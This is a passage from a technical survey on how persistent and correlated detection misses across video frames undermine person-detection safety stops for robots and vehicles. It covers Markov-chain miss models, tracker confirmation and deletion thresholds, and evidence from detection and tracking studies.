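A correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in test data, raises the nine-frame miss probability above the 10⁻⁵ target. At a correlation of 0.3, doubling the number of frames only divides the probability by three. Getting below 10⁻⁵ would take about 635 frames, or 21 seconds at 30 frames per second, during which a person walks 34 m.

### Misses that persist for a while

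A fixed miss rate for each person is a crude picture of someone who straightens up, turns round or steps out from behind a crate. The simplest model that allows for change is a Markov chain with two states, detected and missed, in which the chance of a miss depends only on the state in the previous frame. Writing q for the conditional miss probability, the chance of a miss straight after a miss, the probability of missing a person in all n frames is

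P(missed encounter) = p × qⁿ⁻¹.

If q equals p, the frames are independent and the formula becomes pⁿ. Otherwise only the first frame benefits from the low miss rate, and every later one multiplies the result by q. Gaps last 1/(1 − q) frames on average, so q = 0.5 means two frames and q = 0.8 means five, or half a second at 10 frames per second. For the robot cell, with p = 5%, the chain gives:

| Frames before the last safe moment | Independent | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 |
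|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (plain view) | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.11% |
| 5 (pallet 2 m away) | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.31% | 2.0% |
| 2 (pallet 1.5 m away) | 0.25% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

With q = 0.8, the system is 36 times as likely to miss the person behind the nearer pallet as the person in plain view, compared with 10²¹ times if misses were independent. Short views are still the worst, but the contribution from long views is no longer negligible.

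Correlation also changes how much voting raises the rate of missed encounters. With q = 0.8, requiring two detections in a row raises it from 0.11% to 0.19%, a much smaller relative increase than with independent frames. Requiring eight in a row misses 3.0% of people, compared with 5% for independent frames, because detections, like misses, come in long runs. Voting therefore raises the rate by a smaller factor than the binomial formula gives, but the rate without voting is far higher than with independent frames.

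Tracking researchers have used this kind of chain for some time. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) studied laser-based car detection on the KITTI dataset and called it unrealistic to treat frequent detections as independent. They gave each car a hidden state, detectable or not, that follows a Markov chain. In one recording, the detector lost a distant dark car for three frames and then found it again. A tracker that assumes independent misses of 5% each would put the probability that the car still existed at 11%. Motro and Ghosh kept the 5% average but let the effect of a miss halve with each frame, so that a second miss follows the first with probability 0.525. This raises the estimate to about 87%, which fits the car's reappearance. Across ten scenes, the change improved tracking accuracy only slightly, by 0.2 percentage points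 with a strong detector and 1.3 with a weak one. Motro and Ghosh suggest that their tracker already accounted for hidden cars, which left the strong detector with few unexplained misses.

Simulation shows more clearly how much the persistence of misses matters to a moving machine. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) fed a driving program misses from a two-state chain while it followed another car to a red light. They varied the share of time in which the program saw the car ahead and the average time between changes of state, up to 10 seconds. Seeing the car more often reduced collisions until the program saw it about 75% of the time, but made no difference beyond that. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect, and with short enough gaps the program avoided collisions even when it rarely saw the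 car. The researchers chose these misses by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how real detectors behave.

Three years later, much of the same team fitted the chain to recorded data. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, replayed the 1,000 twenty-second scenes of the nuScenes driving dataset through an open-source perception program. They counted how often a detection or a miss followed a detection, and how often each followed a miss. They estimated separate probabilities for each direction, each 10 m of distance and four levels of visibility. This split affects how to interpret q, because hidden people produce long runs of misses. If an analyst pools them with visible people, the chain attributes differences between people to persistence. Splitting the data removes part of that error. But annotators marked the scenes only twice a second, so the fitted probabilities describe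 changes over half a second, in which a person walks 80 cm, and can't supply a q for a camera that takes ten images a second.

*TRIM* (2026), a newer study on the same dataset, provides indirect evidence that failures persist. It describes a monitor that uses the internal signals of a three-dimensional object detector to predict whether the current or a later frame will contain a missed object. The monitor predicted the next frame's failures as well as the current frame's, and did only modestly worse up to 1.5 seconds ahead. If failures were independent, signals from the current frame would contain no information about later ones. However, the labels record only that a frame contains a miss, not which object was missed. A detector on a car standing at a crowded junction can keep missing people, possibly different ones each time, so the result is weaker evidence about any single person. The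 monitor is also far from ready to stop a machine, because when set to catch 95% of failures, its best version raised false alarms on 76% of the good frames.

A chain can also have hidden states in which detection is easy or hard, with misses possible in both. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) uses such a chain for errors in predicting where road users will go. The errors come from a low-error or a high-error mode and are independent only within a mode. For person detection, the modes could be standing in the open and crouching behind a bench, and a gap in detection would then last about as long as the person crouches.

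### People the detector never finds

Every gap in a Markov chain ends sooner or later. But the network may never respond to the worker in the protective suit, at any distance. If the detector never finds a share w of people, then

P(missed encounter) = w + (1 − w) × P(missed encounter for everyone else).

Adding frames reduces only the second term, so if w is one in a thousand, the result cannot fall below one in a thousand.

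The overall miss rate does little to reveal such a group. Suppose the Fraunhofer detector never found 1% of the people in its test set. They would account for 75 of the 7,532 annotations and 4% of the misses, and the detector would miss everyone else about 24% of the time. The probability of missing a person in nine successive frames would be 1.0%, almost all of it from this group. To lower w, a designer has to change the network's input or training, with a second viewing angle, another type of sensor or better training data.

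Correlated misses closely resemble what safety engineers call common-cause failures, which disable several redundant channels at once. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes how engineers split each component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a part from events that disable the whole group. The beta factor (unrelated to the beta distribution) is the group part divided by λ. Adding channels reduces the contribution of the independent part but not that of the group part. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a study of driverless freight trains, puts the probability that one module overlooks an obstacle at between 0.0016 and 0.005, and combines three modules to reach the required hazard rate. Three modules at 0.0016 would all overlook the same obstacle with probability 4 × 10⁻⁹ if they failed independently. If 1% of one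 module's misses also affected the other two, the probability would be 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, about 4,000 times as high. Successive frames from one camera, processed by one network, have far more in common than three separate modules do.

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* also compares several failure models with the same beta factor for any two components. They agree about pairs and differ about larger groups. Frames behave the same way. Each row of the next table has a per-frame miss rate of 5%, and in every row except the first a miss follows a miss half the time:

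| Model | 2 frames | 5 frames | 18 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent frames | 0.25% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Markov chain | 2.5% | 0.31% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Beta-distributed miss rates | 2.5% | 0.97% | 0.26% |
| 2.4% of people never found, the rest missed at random | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Measuring only how often one miss follows another can't distinguish the last three rows, although their 18-frame results differ by a factor of more than 60,000. Separating them requires recordings that follow each person for the length of an encounter. Fitting a Markov chain to pairs of frames is therefore risky, and the Markov chain is the most optimistic of the three correlated models here.

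### What a faster camera adds

At 30 frames per second instead of 10, the robot cell has 54 frames, and pⁿ falls to 6 × 10⁻⁷¹. Correlation removes almost all of this benefit, because people and obstacles change no faster when the camera records more frames.

For the chain with p = 5% and q = 0.8 at 10 frames per second, the correlation between neighbouring frames is (q − p)/(1 − p), or 0.789. If it fades at a fixed rate per second, the correlation between frames a thirtieth of a second apart is the cube root of 0.789, or 0.924, because three of these shorter steps span one original step. The new conditional miss probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.924 = 0.928, and the probability of missing 54 frames in a row is 0.05 × 0.928⁵³.

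| Frames per second | Frames in 1.8 s | Conditional miss probability | Missed encounters per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 0.642 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.800 | 1.13 |
| 30 | 54 | 0.928 | 0.95 |
| No limit | | | 0.88 |

Tripling the frame rate prevents about one missed encounter in six, and no frame rate could prevent more than about one in five. Giving the system one more second to detect the person at the original frame rate reduces missed encounters to 0.12 per 1,000, but requires 1.6 m more clear floor.

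A value of q therefore means little without the time between frames. If an engineer measured 0.8 at 10 frames per second and used it for a camera running at 30, the formula would give 4 × 10⁻⁷, about 2,600 times too low. The chain may also slightly underestimate the faster camera's failures, because it assumes that a miss can end at any instant, while a worker tying a shoe stays down for several seconds.

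### The effective number of independent frames

A convenient summary of the effect of correlation is the number of independent frames that would give the same result as the correlated ones. Two versions of this number are common, and they are used for different questions.

For missed encounters, the effective number is the exponent that makes the simple formula correct:

effective n = ln P(missed encounter) / ln p.

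In the robot cell, 18 frames count as 4.9 independent frames if q is 0.5 and as 2.3 if q is 0.8. At q = 0.8, it takes 13 more frames to gain the equivalent of one more independent frame. Running at 30 frames per second gives 54 frames, but these also count as 2.3. If the detector never finds 2.4% of people, any number of frames counts as about 1.2. The Fraunhofer detector's nine frames count as 3.1 at a correlation of 0.3.

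The other version answers how precisely a test measures an average. Here n correlated frames count as roughly n divided by

1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …),

where ρ₁ is the correlation between neighbouring frames, ρ₂ between frames two apart, and so on. For the chain with q = 0.8, this divisor is 8.5, so an hour of video of one person, 36,000 frames at 10 per second, is worth about 4,200 independent frames. This is the divisor that Thumm and colleagues use to reduce their sample size. They also divide by two, because their test data contain two interleaved versions of each recording. The confidence limit on their failure rate is wider as a result, and more believable.

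The two numbers aren't interchangeable. Dividing 18 frames by 8.5 and using the result as n in pⁿ happens to give nearly the right answer for the robot cell, but it is far too optimistic for longer encounters. It also can't reveal that the detector always misses a certain group of people if the recordings include nobody from that group.

Ignoring the correction for correlation makes test data look more precise than they are. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how likely a simulated car is to brake in time for a stationary one. Its model gives the detector a range of detection probabilities for each stretch of distance, and each frame's result depends only on the current distance, not on earlier frames. The data are 181,000 images from 500 approaches, or about 362 images per approach and eight or nine for every 5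 m of road in each approach. The statistical method used to set the ranges treats all images as independent trials. If images from the same approach and the same 5 m had a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size for each stretch would be less than a third of the number of images.

Their predictions were nevertheless consistent with 500 further simulated runs. The car crashed 330 times, and the model's range contained the true rate for every width of distance step they tried. The predictions of simpler models, which used single estimates instead of ranges, never included it. But every run used the same red Toyota as the obstacle, so the test largely excluded correlation caused by differences between obstacles, which is the most harmful kind over many frames. The model also widens its ranges to allow for changes in detection probability within each step, which may have compensated for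 some of the remaining correlation.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) makes the opposite assumption, that a dangerous region that is hard to detect at one moment is likely to be hard to detect at the next. Pai's sign detector shows how much this assumption matters. The system examines 12 images before the aircraft gets too close to stop, and its limit for failing to recognize signs is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, which allows for an average of two signs. If one detection were enough and the images were independent, the network could miss the sign in 49% of images and still meet the limit. With a conditional miss probability of 0.8, it could miss the sign in only 0.23%. If the network never recognized one sign in 5,000, perhaps because of dirt or glare, that alone would reach the limit.

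### Combining uncertainty estimates over time

Some systems estimate how likely each output is to be wrong, and could in principle use these estimates to account for correlation while they run. Multiplying the estimates from successive frames would wrongly treat the errors as independent, as pⁿ does. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) describes an alternative for recognizing traffic signs. A separate component, the wrapper, stores recent outputs and their uncertainties in a buffer and calculates additional factors from the series. A model then estimates the uncertainty of the combined result from these factors and the image quality. Because this method uses the series as a whole, it doesn't have to assume independence.

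This approach doesn't cover the failure that matters most for a safety stop. A traffic-sign recognizer has to decide what a sign means, so it always produces an output that can be given an uncertainty. But if a person detector produces no box for a kneeling worker in any frame, there is nothing to attach an uncertainty to, and the buffer stays empty, just as it does when nobody is there.

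## How tracking covers some misses and prolongs others

Most systems that follow people through a video use a tracker rather than voting over frames. A tracker keeps a record of each person, called a track, and extends it whenever the detector finds that person again. Once a track exists, the system can estimate the person's position in frames where the detector missed them. But a track can only start from detections, so tracking can't help with a person the detector hasn't yet found.

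### How a tracker works

The usual method is tracking by detection. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) reduced it to a few steps that many later trackers have kept. When a new frame arrives, the tracker predicts where each known person's box should now be, assuming constant speed. It then measures how much each predicted box overlaps each detected box and pairs them to maximize total overlap, rejecting pairs that overlap too little. For each pair, a Kalman filter corrects the track's position, size and speed by averaging the prediction and the measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. An unmatched detection may be a new person, so the tracker opens a provisional track. An unmatched track keeps its predicted position, and the tracker adds one to its count of missed frames.

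A provisional track becomes a full track after H detections, which keeps out most stray false boxes. The tracker deletes a track after R successive frames without a match. In *Online Multi-Object Tracking with Dual Matching Attention Networks*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2019) set H to 0.2 times the frame rate and R to twice the frame rate, which is 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second. They chose the values that scored best on a set of pedestrian videos. The score adds up missed people, false boxes and confused identities, so a missed person counts no more than a false box. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, a study of attacks on trackers, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe the same values as recommended but note that systems in real use usually have smaller ones.

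Other designs vary widely in how long they keep an unmatched track. Bewley and colleagues delete a track after a single missed frame. *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) requires five detections and an age of at least half a second for a full track, and deletes a full track after half a second without a match.

### One person, three gaps

The effect of R = 60 and H = 6 depends on when the misses occur. In the robot cell, with a 30-frame-per-second camera, suppose the robot stops when a track is nearby and restarts automatically when none is. The tracker needs six detections in a row to confirm a track, deletes a track on the 60th consecutive miss, and sends its predicted positions to the robot.

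| Time | Detector | Tracker | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 s | Misses the arriving person in 12 frames | No track | Moving |
| 0.4 to 0.57 s | Finds the person in six frames | Confirms a track on the sixth | Receives the stop command at 0.57 s |
| From 10 s | Misses the person in 10 frames | Continues with predictions | Stays stopped |
| 20 to 23 s | Misses the crouching person in 90 frames | Deletes the track after 2 s | Restarts |
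| 23 to 23.17 s | Finds the person in six frames | Confirms a new track on the sixth | Receives the stop command at 23.17 s |

The ten-frame gap in the established track has no effect. The 90-frame gap leaves the person without a track for 36 frames, or 1.2 s, and the robot then needs another 0.7 s to react and stop. In general, a gap of L frames in an established track has no effect if L is below R, and otherwise leaves the person without a track for L − R + H frames. A gap of L frames at first appearance leaves the person without a track for L + H − 1 frames, five more than if the robot had reacted to the first detection.

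A person walks only 27 cm in five frames, but a miss during confirmation restarts the count. At a 5% miss rate with independent frames, only about three people in 100 million would never be detected six times in a row in the 54 frames available. For largely hidden people, with a miss rate of 27%, the figure would be 4.8%, even though the detector would almost certainly find each of them at least once. When misses are correlated, the requirement matters for everybody. For the Markov chain with a conditional miss probability of 0.8 at 10 frames per second, waiting for six detections raises missed encounters at 30 frames per second from 0.95 to 2.2 per 1,000.

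### Predictions that never reach the machine

The ten-frame gap is harmless only because the tracker outputs its predictions. *Detecting Invisible People* (Khurana, Dave and Ramanan, 2020) points out that common trackers predict the positions of hidden people internally and use those predictions to recognize people when they reappear, but omit the predictions from their output. Omitting them improves benchmark scores, because benchmarks penalize inaccurate predicted boxes. A machine that reads only the output therefore has no position for the person during any gap.

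In *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026) gave the same pedestrian detections, from a mobile robot's laser sensor, to six published trackers and one of their own. They examined gaps in the detections of people whom the detector had found continuously for at least half a second before the gap. One second into a gap, SimpleTrack still reported the right person in roughly the right place in 45.4% of cases, the researchers' own tracker did so in 37.0%, and each of the other five did so in less than 1%. Several of those five had still kept the person in internal memory. After gaps of 0.5 s, for example, Fast-Poly reconnected 78.9% of people with their old tracks, although it had reported a valid position throughout the gap in only about 0.2% of cases.

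Starting a track was also slow. Half a second after the detector first found somebody, the trackers had established a stable track for only 39% to 56% of people. That test is stricter than a stop function needs, because it requires a full second of unbroken output under one identity, and stopping doesn't depend on who the person is. SimpleTrack, the tracker that covered gaps best, processed a median of 2.2 frames per second on a computer of the kind built into robots, far below the researchers' target of 10. It would therefore use up much of the time budget it was supposed to protect.

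### Wrong speeds and lost histories

A tracker predicts where a missed person will be from an estimate of their speed, so errors in that estimate carry over into the prediction. In *Observation-Centric SORT*, Cao, Pang and colleagues (2022) analysed how these errors grow while a tracker has no detections to correct it. In a common set of pedestrian videos, people move about two pixels sideways per frame, so a one-pixel error in position can distort the speed by half. The position error then grows in proportion to the length of the gap. Cao and colleagues write that ten missed frames can shift the estimated position by as much as a person's size. Their formula gives a typical error of about 14 pixels for a person 50 pixels wide, so a shift that large would be unusual, but the typical error is still big enough to spoil some matches. When the detector finds the person again, the track often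 keeps its wrong speed and soon loses them a second time. Their remedy is to draw a path between the last detection and the new one and recalculate the speed from it.

For a machine that plans around people's expected movements, a wrong velocity estimate can be more dangerous than a missed detection. A driverless vehicle may continue towards an approaching person if its track shows them moving away. Using the person's last known position would be safer in that case. Jia and colleagues showed that an attacker can cause this error deliberately by shifting a detected box for a few frames.

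When a tracker loses a person's history, it has to estimate their movement again, even if the old track had followed them for ten seconds. Bewley and colleagues start every new track with a speed of zero, because one detection contains no information about movement. Someone walking into a vehicle's path therefore appears at first to be standing beside it. Before the fatal crash of an automated Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the software discarded the pedestrian's tracking history whenever it reclassified her. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados allow trackers half a second of continuous detections to estimate a person's movement, and a person walks 0.8 m in that time.

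### How often a gap outlasts a track

The number of lost tracks per hour depends on how often the detector misses the same person in at least R successive frames. A run of at least L misses begins wherever L misses follow a detection. If a person is in view for N frames per hour and the frames are independent, the expected number of such runs is

N × (1 − p) × pᴸ.

With L = 9, this gives the 0.33 runs per hour found earlier for the Fraunhofer detector. For the Markov chain, let r be the chance of a miss straight after a detection. Over a long period, gaps begin as often as they end, so (1 − p) × r must equal p × (1 − q). Each gap then has to continue for L − 1 more frames, which gives

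N × p × (1 − q) × qᴸ⁻¹.

If q equals p, the two formulas agree. The table applies them to a detector with a 5% miss rate and one person who stays in view for an hour at 30 frames per second. Its q values of 0.79 and 0.93 are equivalent to 0.5 and 0.8 at 10 frames per second.

| Gap of at least | Independent frames | q = 0.79 | q = 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 5,130 | 1,131 | 389 |
| 6 frames (0.2 s) | 0.0016 | 349 | 268 |
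| 15 frames (0.5 s) | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 42 | 137 |
| 30 frames (1 s) | 10⁻³⁴ | 1.2 | 45 |
| 60 frames (2 s) | 9 × 10⁻⁷⁴ | 0.001 | 4.7 |

With independent frames, a tracker with R = 60 would effectively never lose anyone. At q = 0.93 it loses the person almost five times an hour, even though the detector has the same per-frame miss rate and far fewer separate gaps. Each loss lasts about 19 frames on average, including the wait for six new detections, so the person is without a track for about three seconds an hour. The detector alone would miss them for 180 seconds an hour.

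The formulas leave out gaps at the start of an encounter, because no detection comes before them. The earlier probability of p × qᴸ⁻¹ per arrival still applies to those gaps, whatever the value of R. R also makes no difference for people the detector never finds, since they never get a track.

### Measuring delay instead of accuracy

Average precision can't show how long a detector takes to find somebody, because it scores every frame separately. *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (Mao, Yang and Dally, 2019) describes two detectors that get the same score, although one finds an object only in the second half of its appearance and the other finds it in every other frame. The paper therefore measures delay, the number of frames between an object's appearance and its first detection, averaged over six false-alarm levels and capped at 30 frames. Its data contain 666 appearances of objects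 such as cars, dogs and birds.

In one test, deleting the first five detections of every object from a detector's output lowered its average precision only from 0.64 to 0.63, but raised its average detection delay from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. Published methods showed the same mismatch. One that combines image features from several frames raised average precision from 0.642 to 0.675 but increased the delay from 9.0 to 10.2 frames, because its confidence score for a new object rises slowly.

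Mao and colleagues also tested the independence assumption. If a detector had the same chance of finding an object in every frame, the average delay would determine how many objects it finds very late. For a detector called R-FCN, this predicts that 5.3% of objects would take more than 100 frames to find, but 10.2% did. For Faster R-CNN, the prediction was 0.4% and the result was 3.6%. The average delays include the late objects, which raises the predictions, so the comparison understates the excess. Most of the late objects they inspected were blurred, very small in the image or largely hidden. These results don't provide a rate for people, but the excess of very long delays is what one would expect if some objects are much harder to detect than others.

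*nuScenes* (2019), which introduced the driving dataset of that name, defines two similar measures. Track initialization duration is the time until a system first detects an object, and longest gap duration is the longest interruption in the object's track. If the system never tracks an object, both equal the whole time the object was there. Persistent misses therefore count toward the score, but an average can still hide them. A person the system never detects during a 1.8-second approach adds only 1.8 s, less than a person in a safe corner detected after 3 s. A machine designer needs the share of people whose detection delay exceeds the time available.

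### Where hidden people get lost

He, Yu and Wong (2026, *GateTrace*) studied systems that count people crossing a line, and traced where these systems lose hidden people between the detector and the final report. In videos from stadium tunnels, one system recorded 103 of 129 crossings by clearly visible people but only 40 of 138 by people who were mostly hidden. The stadium videos had no annotations that followed each person, so the researchers moved to MOT20, a public set of crowd videos that has them.

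On two of its sequences, three trackers that shared one detector reported 93% to 97% of crossings by people at least three-quarters visible. For people less than a quarter visible, they reported 19% to 33%. A fourth tracker, BASE, reported 78% of these hidden crossings, but its developers had tuned it on the same videos, and it uses later frames, which a machine that must react immediately doesn't have. For each missed crossing, the researchers recorded the stage at which it disappeared:

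| Tracker | Hidden crossings missed, of 427 | No box linked to the person | Boxes, but no crossing in the track | Track not far enough past the line | Crossing credited to nobody or to someone else | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 287 | 117 | 52 | 34 | 54 | 30 |
| OC-SORT | 348 | 165 | 111 | 37 | 17 | 18 |
| BASE | 92 | 26 | 28 | 25 | 8 | 5 |

For a machine that only has to stop, the most serious losses are those without a linked box. ByteTrack had no linked box for 117 of the 427 people, or 27%, from one second before the crossing until one second after it. This figure somewhat overstates the danger because the rule used by He and colleagues links a box to a person only if it overlaps them by at least half and fits them clearly better than it fits anyone else. A box around two people may therefore count as a loss even though a robot would have stopped for it. In most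 of the other cases, the tracker had found the person and the counting rules failed later.

Loosening the later rules recovered few people. On two other sequences, removing them raised BASE's count of hidden crossings from about 115 to about 128 of 180, but lowered the share of its reports that matched a real crossing in the reference list from about 96% to 77%. Giving another system the annotated boxes instead of the detector's raised its count to 173 of 180, partly because the annotated boxes are more accurately placed.

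In one experiment, He and colleagues isolated the effect of clustering by deleting half of each person's annotated boxes and running the rest through the same tracker and counting rules. The system reported 89.6% of crossings when the deletions were scattered and about 22% when they came in unbroken blocks, although the per-frame miss rate was 50% both times. Some of the difference comes from a rule that discards the record of which side of the line a person was on after a gap of more than half a second, but any tracker that deletes tracks has a similar limit.

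### Remembering people who have left

A larger R would cover more of the long gaps. In the chain with q = 0.93, raising R from 60 to 120 frames cuts the expected losses from 4.7 to about 0.05 per hour. However, a larger R also keeps tracks longer after people have left. If 60 people an hour leave by walking behind a pillar, their leftover tracks keep the robot stopped for up to two minutes per hour with R = 60, and up to ten with R = 300. Tracks from false detections that pass confirmation are held for the same R frames.

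The remembered position also becomes less useful the longer a miss lasts. If a person stops walking just as the detector loses them, a tracker that assumes constant speed places them 3.2 m too far along after two seconds. A cautious designer would treat them as if they could be anywhere within 3.2 m of where the detector last found them. In the robot cell this covers most of the floor, so the robot has to stand still anyway. Bewley and colleagues gave this drift and the growing number of tracks to process as reasons for deleting tracks early.

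*Immortal Tracker* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) never deletes a track. On recordings from Waymo's automated cars, this cut identity switches, where a vehicle reappears under a new identity, from 2,891 to 114. For pedestrians, the share of misses was 28.3%, compared with 29.2% for a similar tracker that deletes tracks after two frames, while false positives rose from 10.3% to 11.0%. Because the tracker doesn't report predicted positions during gaps, keeping every track makes identities more consistent but removes few of the misses.

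Khurana and colleagues did report the predictions. On their own, these found many more hidden people but also produced many wrong boxes. To remove the wrong boxes, they estimated the distance to every visible surface in the image. If a predicted person would be in the open space between the camera and the nearest surface, the detector should have found them, so the system suppresses the box or deletes the track. Together with better motion prediction, this raised the score for people less than 10% visible from 28.4% to 39.8%, compared with 68.5% for people in general.

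In a factory, the same check could remove the tracks of people who are still there. It relies on the detector finding everyone in plain view, but the detector may miss a clearly visible worker in a protective suit. If the detector found the worker briefly and then lost them, the check would delete the track long before R frames had passed, and the robot could restart.

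## How long natural misses last

In the robot cell, the probability of missing a person in all 18 frames ranges from 4 × 10⁻²⁴ to 2.4%, depending on how long misses last. Research on neural networks seems to support both ends of that range. In some experiments, tiny changes to an image change a network's answer, which suggests that misses end quickly. In others, detectors miss people in certain postures or partly hidden positions far more often than other people, which suggests that a miss lasts as long as the person stays in that posture or position.

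### Answers that change between near-identical images

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) showed that moving an image by one pixel could dramatically change the output of InceptionResnetV2, a strong image classifier of the time. Rescaling the image by one pixel had the same effect, as did a barely visible change in an otter's posture. This happens partly because such networks shrink the image in steps, often by keeping only the strongest value in each small block. A feature that moves by one pixel can cross into the next block, so later layers receive different numbers.

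*Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras* (2018) found the same instability in a detector run on images taken one second apart by fixed cameras. Two cars were in a New York alley for about 20 seconds, and the YOLO detector sometimes reported two, sometimes one and sometimes none.

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) ran a larger and more careful test in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* They picked a random frame from each of 3,139 videos and added up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four experts removed every frame with significant movement, a changed background or different blur. The researchers then scored each of 45 classifiers on its worst frame in each group instead of the randomly picked one. Median accuracy fell by 16 points on one dataset and 10 on the other. For three object detectors, mean average precision (average precision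 averaged over object classes) fell by 12 to 16 points.

Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, placed each image of the COCO benchmark on a black background in four positions, at most one pixel apart. They searched for the positions that gave the best and worst scores for the whole set. These scores differed by 5.1 points for RetinaNet, 6.4 for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for CenterNet.

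A detector's average precision can drop without it missing any more objects. Borji (2022), in *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, found that shifting the boxes by one pixel can by itself lower a model's mean average precision by 8.4%, and by 23.1% for small objects. A machine that stops for any box would stop with or without the shift.

Newer networks haven't removed the problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated a slight turn of the camera and found that a one-pixel shift significantly changed the internal representation of about 40% of test images in leading general-purpose networks such as DINOv2. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) tested methods that label every pixel of drone video. Between 16% and 29% of pixels changed label from one sampled frame to the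 next. Correcting for the drone's movement, which was tested on one model, removed only about an eighth of the change. *Albireo* (2026), a framework that saves energy in video detection, handles what it calls detector flicker by filling in an object's predicted position for at most two missed detector runs in a row, and only if the detector was recently confident about the object. That limit is a design choice, not a measured duration.

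### Errors that come together

Most of these tests score a network on its worst frame, but a stop function depends on whether the network gets at least one frame in the group right. A rough estimate from the published figures suggests that misses tend to persist across frames.

One of the classifiers that Shankar and colleagues trained further on video frames was right on 80.8% of the picked frames and on every frame of the group in 65.7% of videos. If errors were independent, it would get every frame right in only about 1% of groups, which typically contain about 20 frames. At least one error occurs in 34.3% of groups, while a randomly picked frame is wrong 19.2% of the time, so in groups with any errors, the classifier is wrong on more than half of the frames on average. For the same network on the second dataset, the share is just under half.

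Fitting a two-state chain to these figures gives a correlation of about 0.80 to 0.85 between frames a tenth of a second apart. The robot-cell chain used q = 0.8 only for illustration, but its correlation of 0.79 suggests that value was realistic or slightly optimistic. Errors would last between half and three quarters of a second on average. With a 5% miss rate, the robot cell would miss 0.14% to 0.37% of people in all 18 frames, compared with 0.11% at q = 0.8. These classifiers name the main object in a picture, which is a different task from finding a person in a hall. The groups also span only 0.6 seconds, so they can't show how longer errors end.

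The one-pixel experiment gives similar evidence. When Manfredi and Wang chose the best of four positions for each image, RetinaNet's score rose only from 56.7 to 59.0. With 256 positions per image, on a sample of 100 images, it rose from 64.2 to 75.1. If each position gave an independent chance of detection, 256 of them would find practically every object. The comparison somewhat understates what shifting can recover, because all objects in an image had to share one position and the score also counts false boxes. Even so, most of the detector's errors persisted at every position tested.

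### Causes that outlast a frame

*How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) sorted 148 missed pedestrians by hand and found that small size and occlusion were the most common causes. A distant person grows in the image while approaching, so small size delays the first detection, and the delay does no harm if it ends before the last safe moment. Occlusion ends only when the person or the obstacle moves.

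Feifel and colleagues separate people hidden by other people from people hidden by objects or cut off by the image edge. In a factory, these cases also differ in duration. Workers who walk past each other block the view for a second or so, while a workbench hides the legs of anyone behind it for as long as they stand there.

The pose study by Khoshkdahan and colleagues measures further causes of misses. The researchers used the annotated positions of 17 joints to calculate whether each pedestrian's legs were together and whether an elbow was bent. They also used the annotated direction each person faced to sort people into front, side and back views. At a threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate for people seen from the side was 6.3 points higher than for people seen from behind and 3.0 points higher than for people facing the camera. It was 4.9 points higher for people with straight arms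 than for people with a bent elbow. Distance doesn't explain the effects of posture. When the researchers kept only people taller than 110 pixels, the difference in miss rate between people with their legs together and people with their legs apart changed by about a tenth of a point.

The choice of detector mattered more. At a threshold of 0.5, legs held together raised the miss rate by 2.1 points for Cascade R-CNN and 14.8 points for YOLOv12-X. People with their legs together are usually standing still, so their images also change least from frame to frame.

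The study uses single images and therefore contains no durations, but it does allow an estimate of the correlation. If each person's miss rate stays constant, the correlation between two frames of the same person is the variance of the personal miss rates divided by p(1 − p). A hidden left ankle raised the average miss rate by 22.7 points, a given joint was hidden in about 39% of people, and the overall miss rate was 22.5%. This one attribute therefore contributes

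ρ = 0.39 × 0.61 × 0.227² / (0.225 × 0.775) ≈ 0.07.

The figure for YOLOv12-X alone is 0.17. A correlation of 0.01 was enough to push the Fraunhofer detector's nine-frame result above 10⁻⁵. Some ankles are hidden only by the person's other leg, and only for part of a stride, so the lasting contribution is smaller than 0.07. Posture, clothing and viewing direction add to that contribution.

Some attributes of a person, such as age and sex, do not change during an encounter. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults and had a miss rate 1.19 percentage points higher for women than for men.

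Kurzidem and colleagues found their three failure groups (hidden people, unusual postures and unexpected clothing) in the relevant setting, a room with a robot arm and ceiling cameras. They trace the posture problem to training data in which people mostly walk or stand upright. They list situations with example images but give no miss rate for each, so their evidence shows that these causes exist but not how often they occur.

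One of their examples, a detector missing a worker carrying a box, seems to conflict with the street data, where detectors did better on people with bent elbows, who are often carrying something. This is probably because a phone or a shopping bag leaves the outline of the body visible, while a large box seen from above covers most of it. A factory has to test with its own loads to know how well its detector finds people carrying them.

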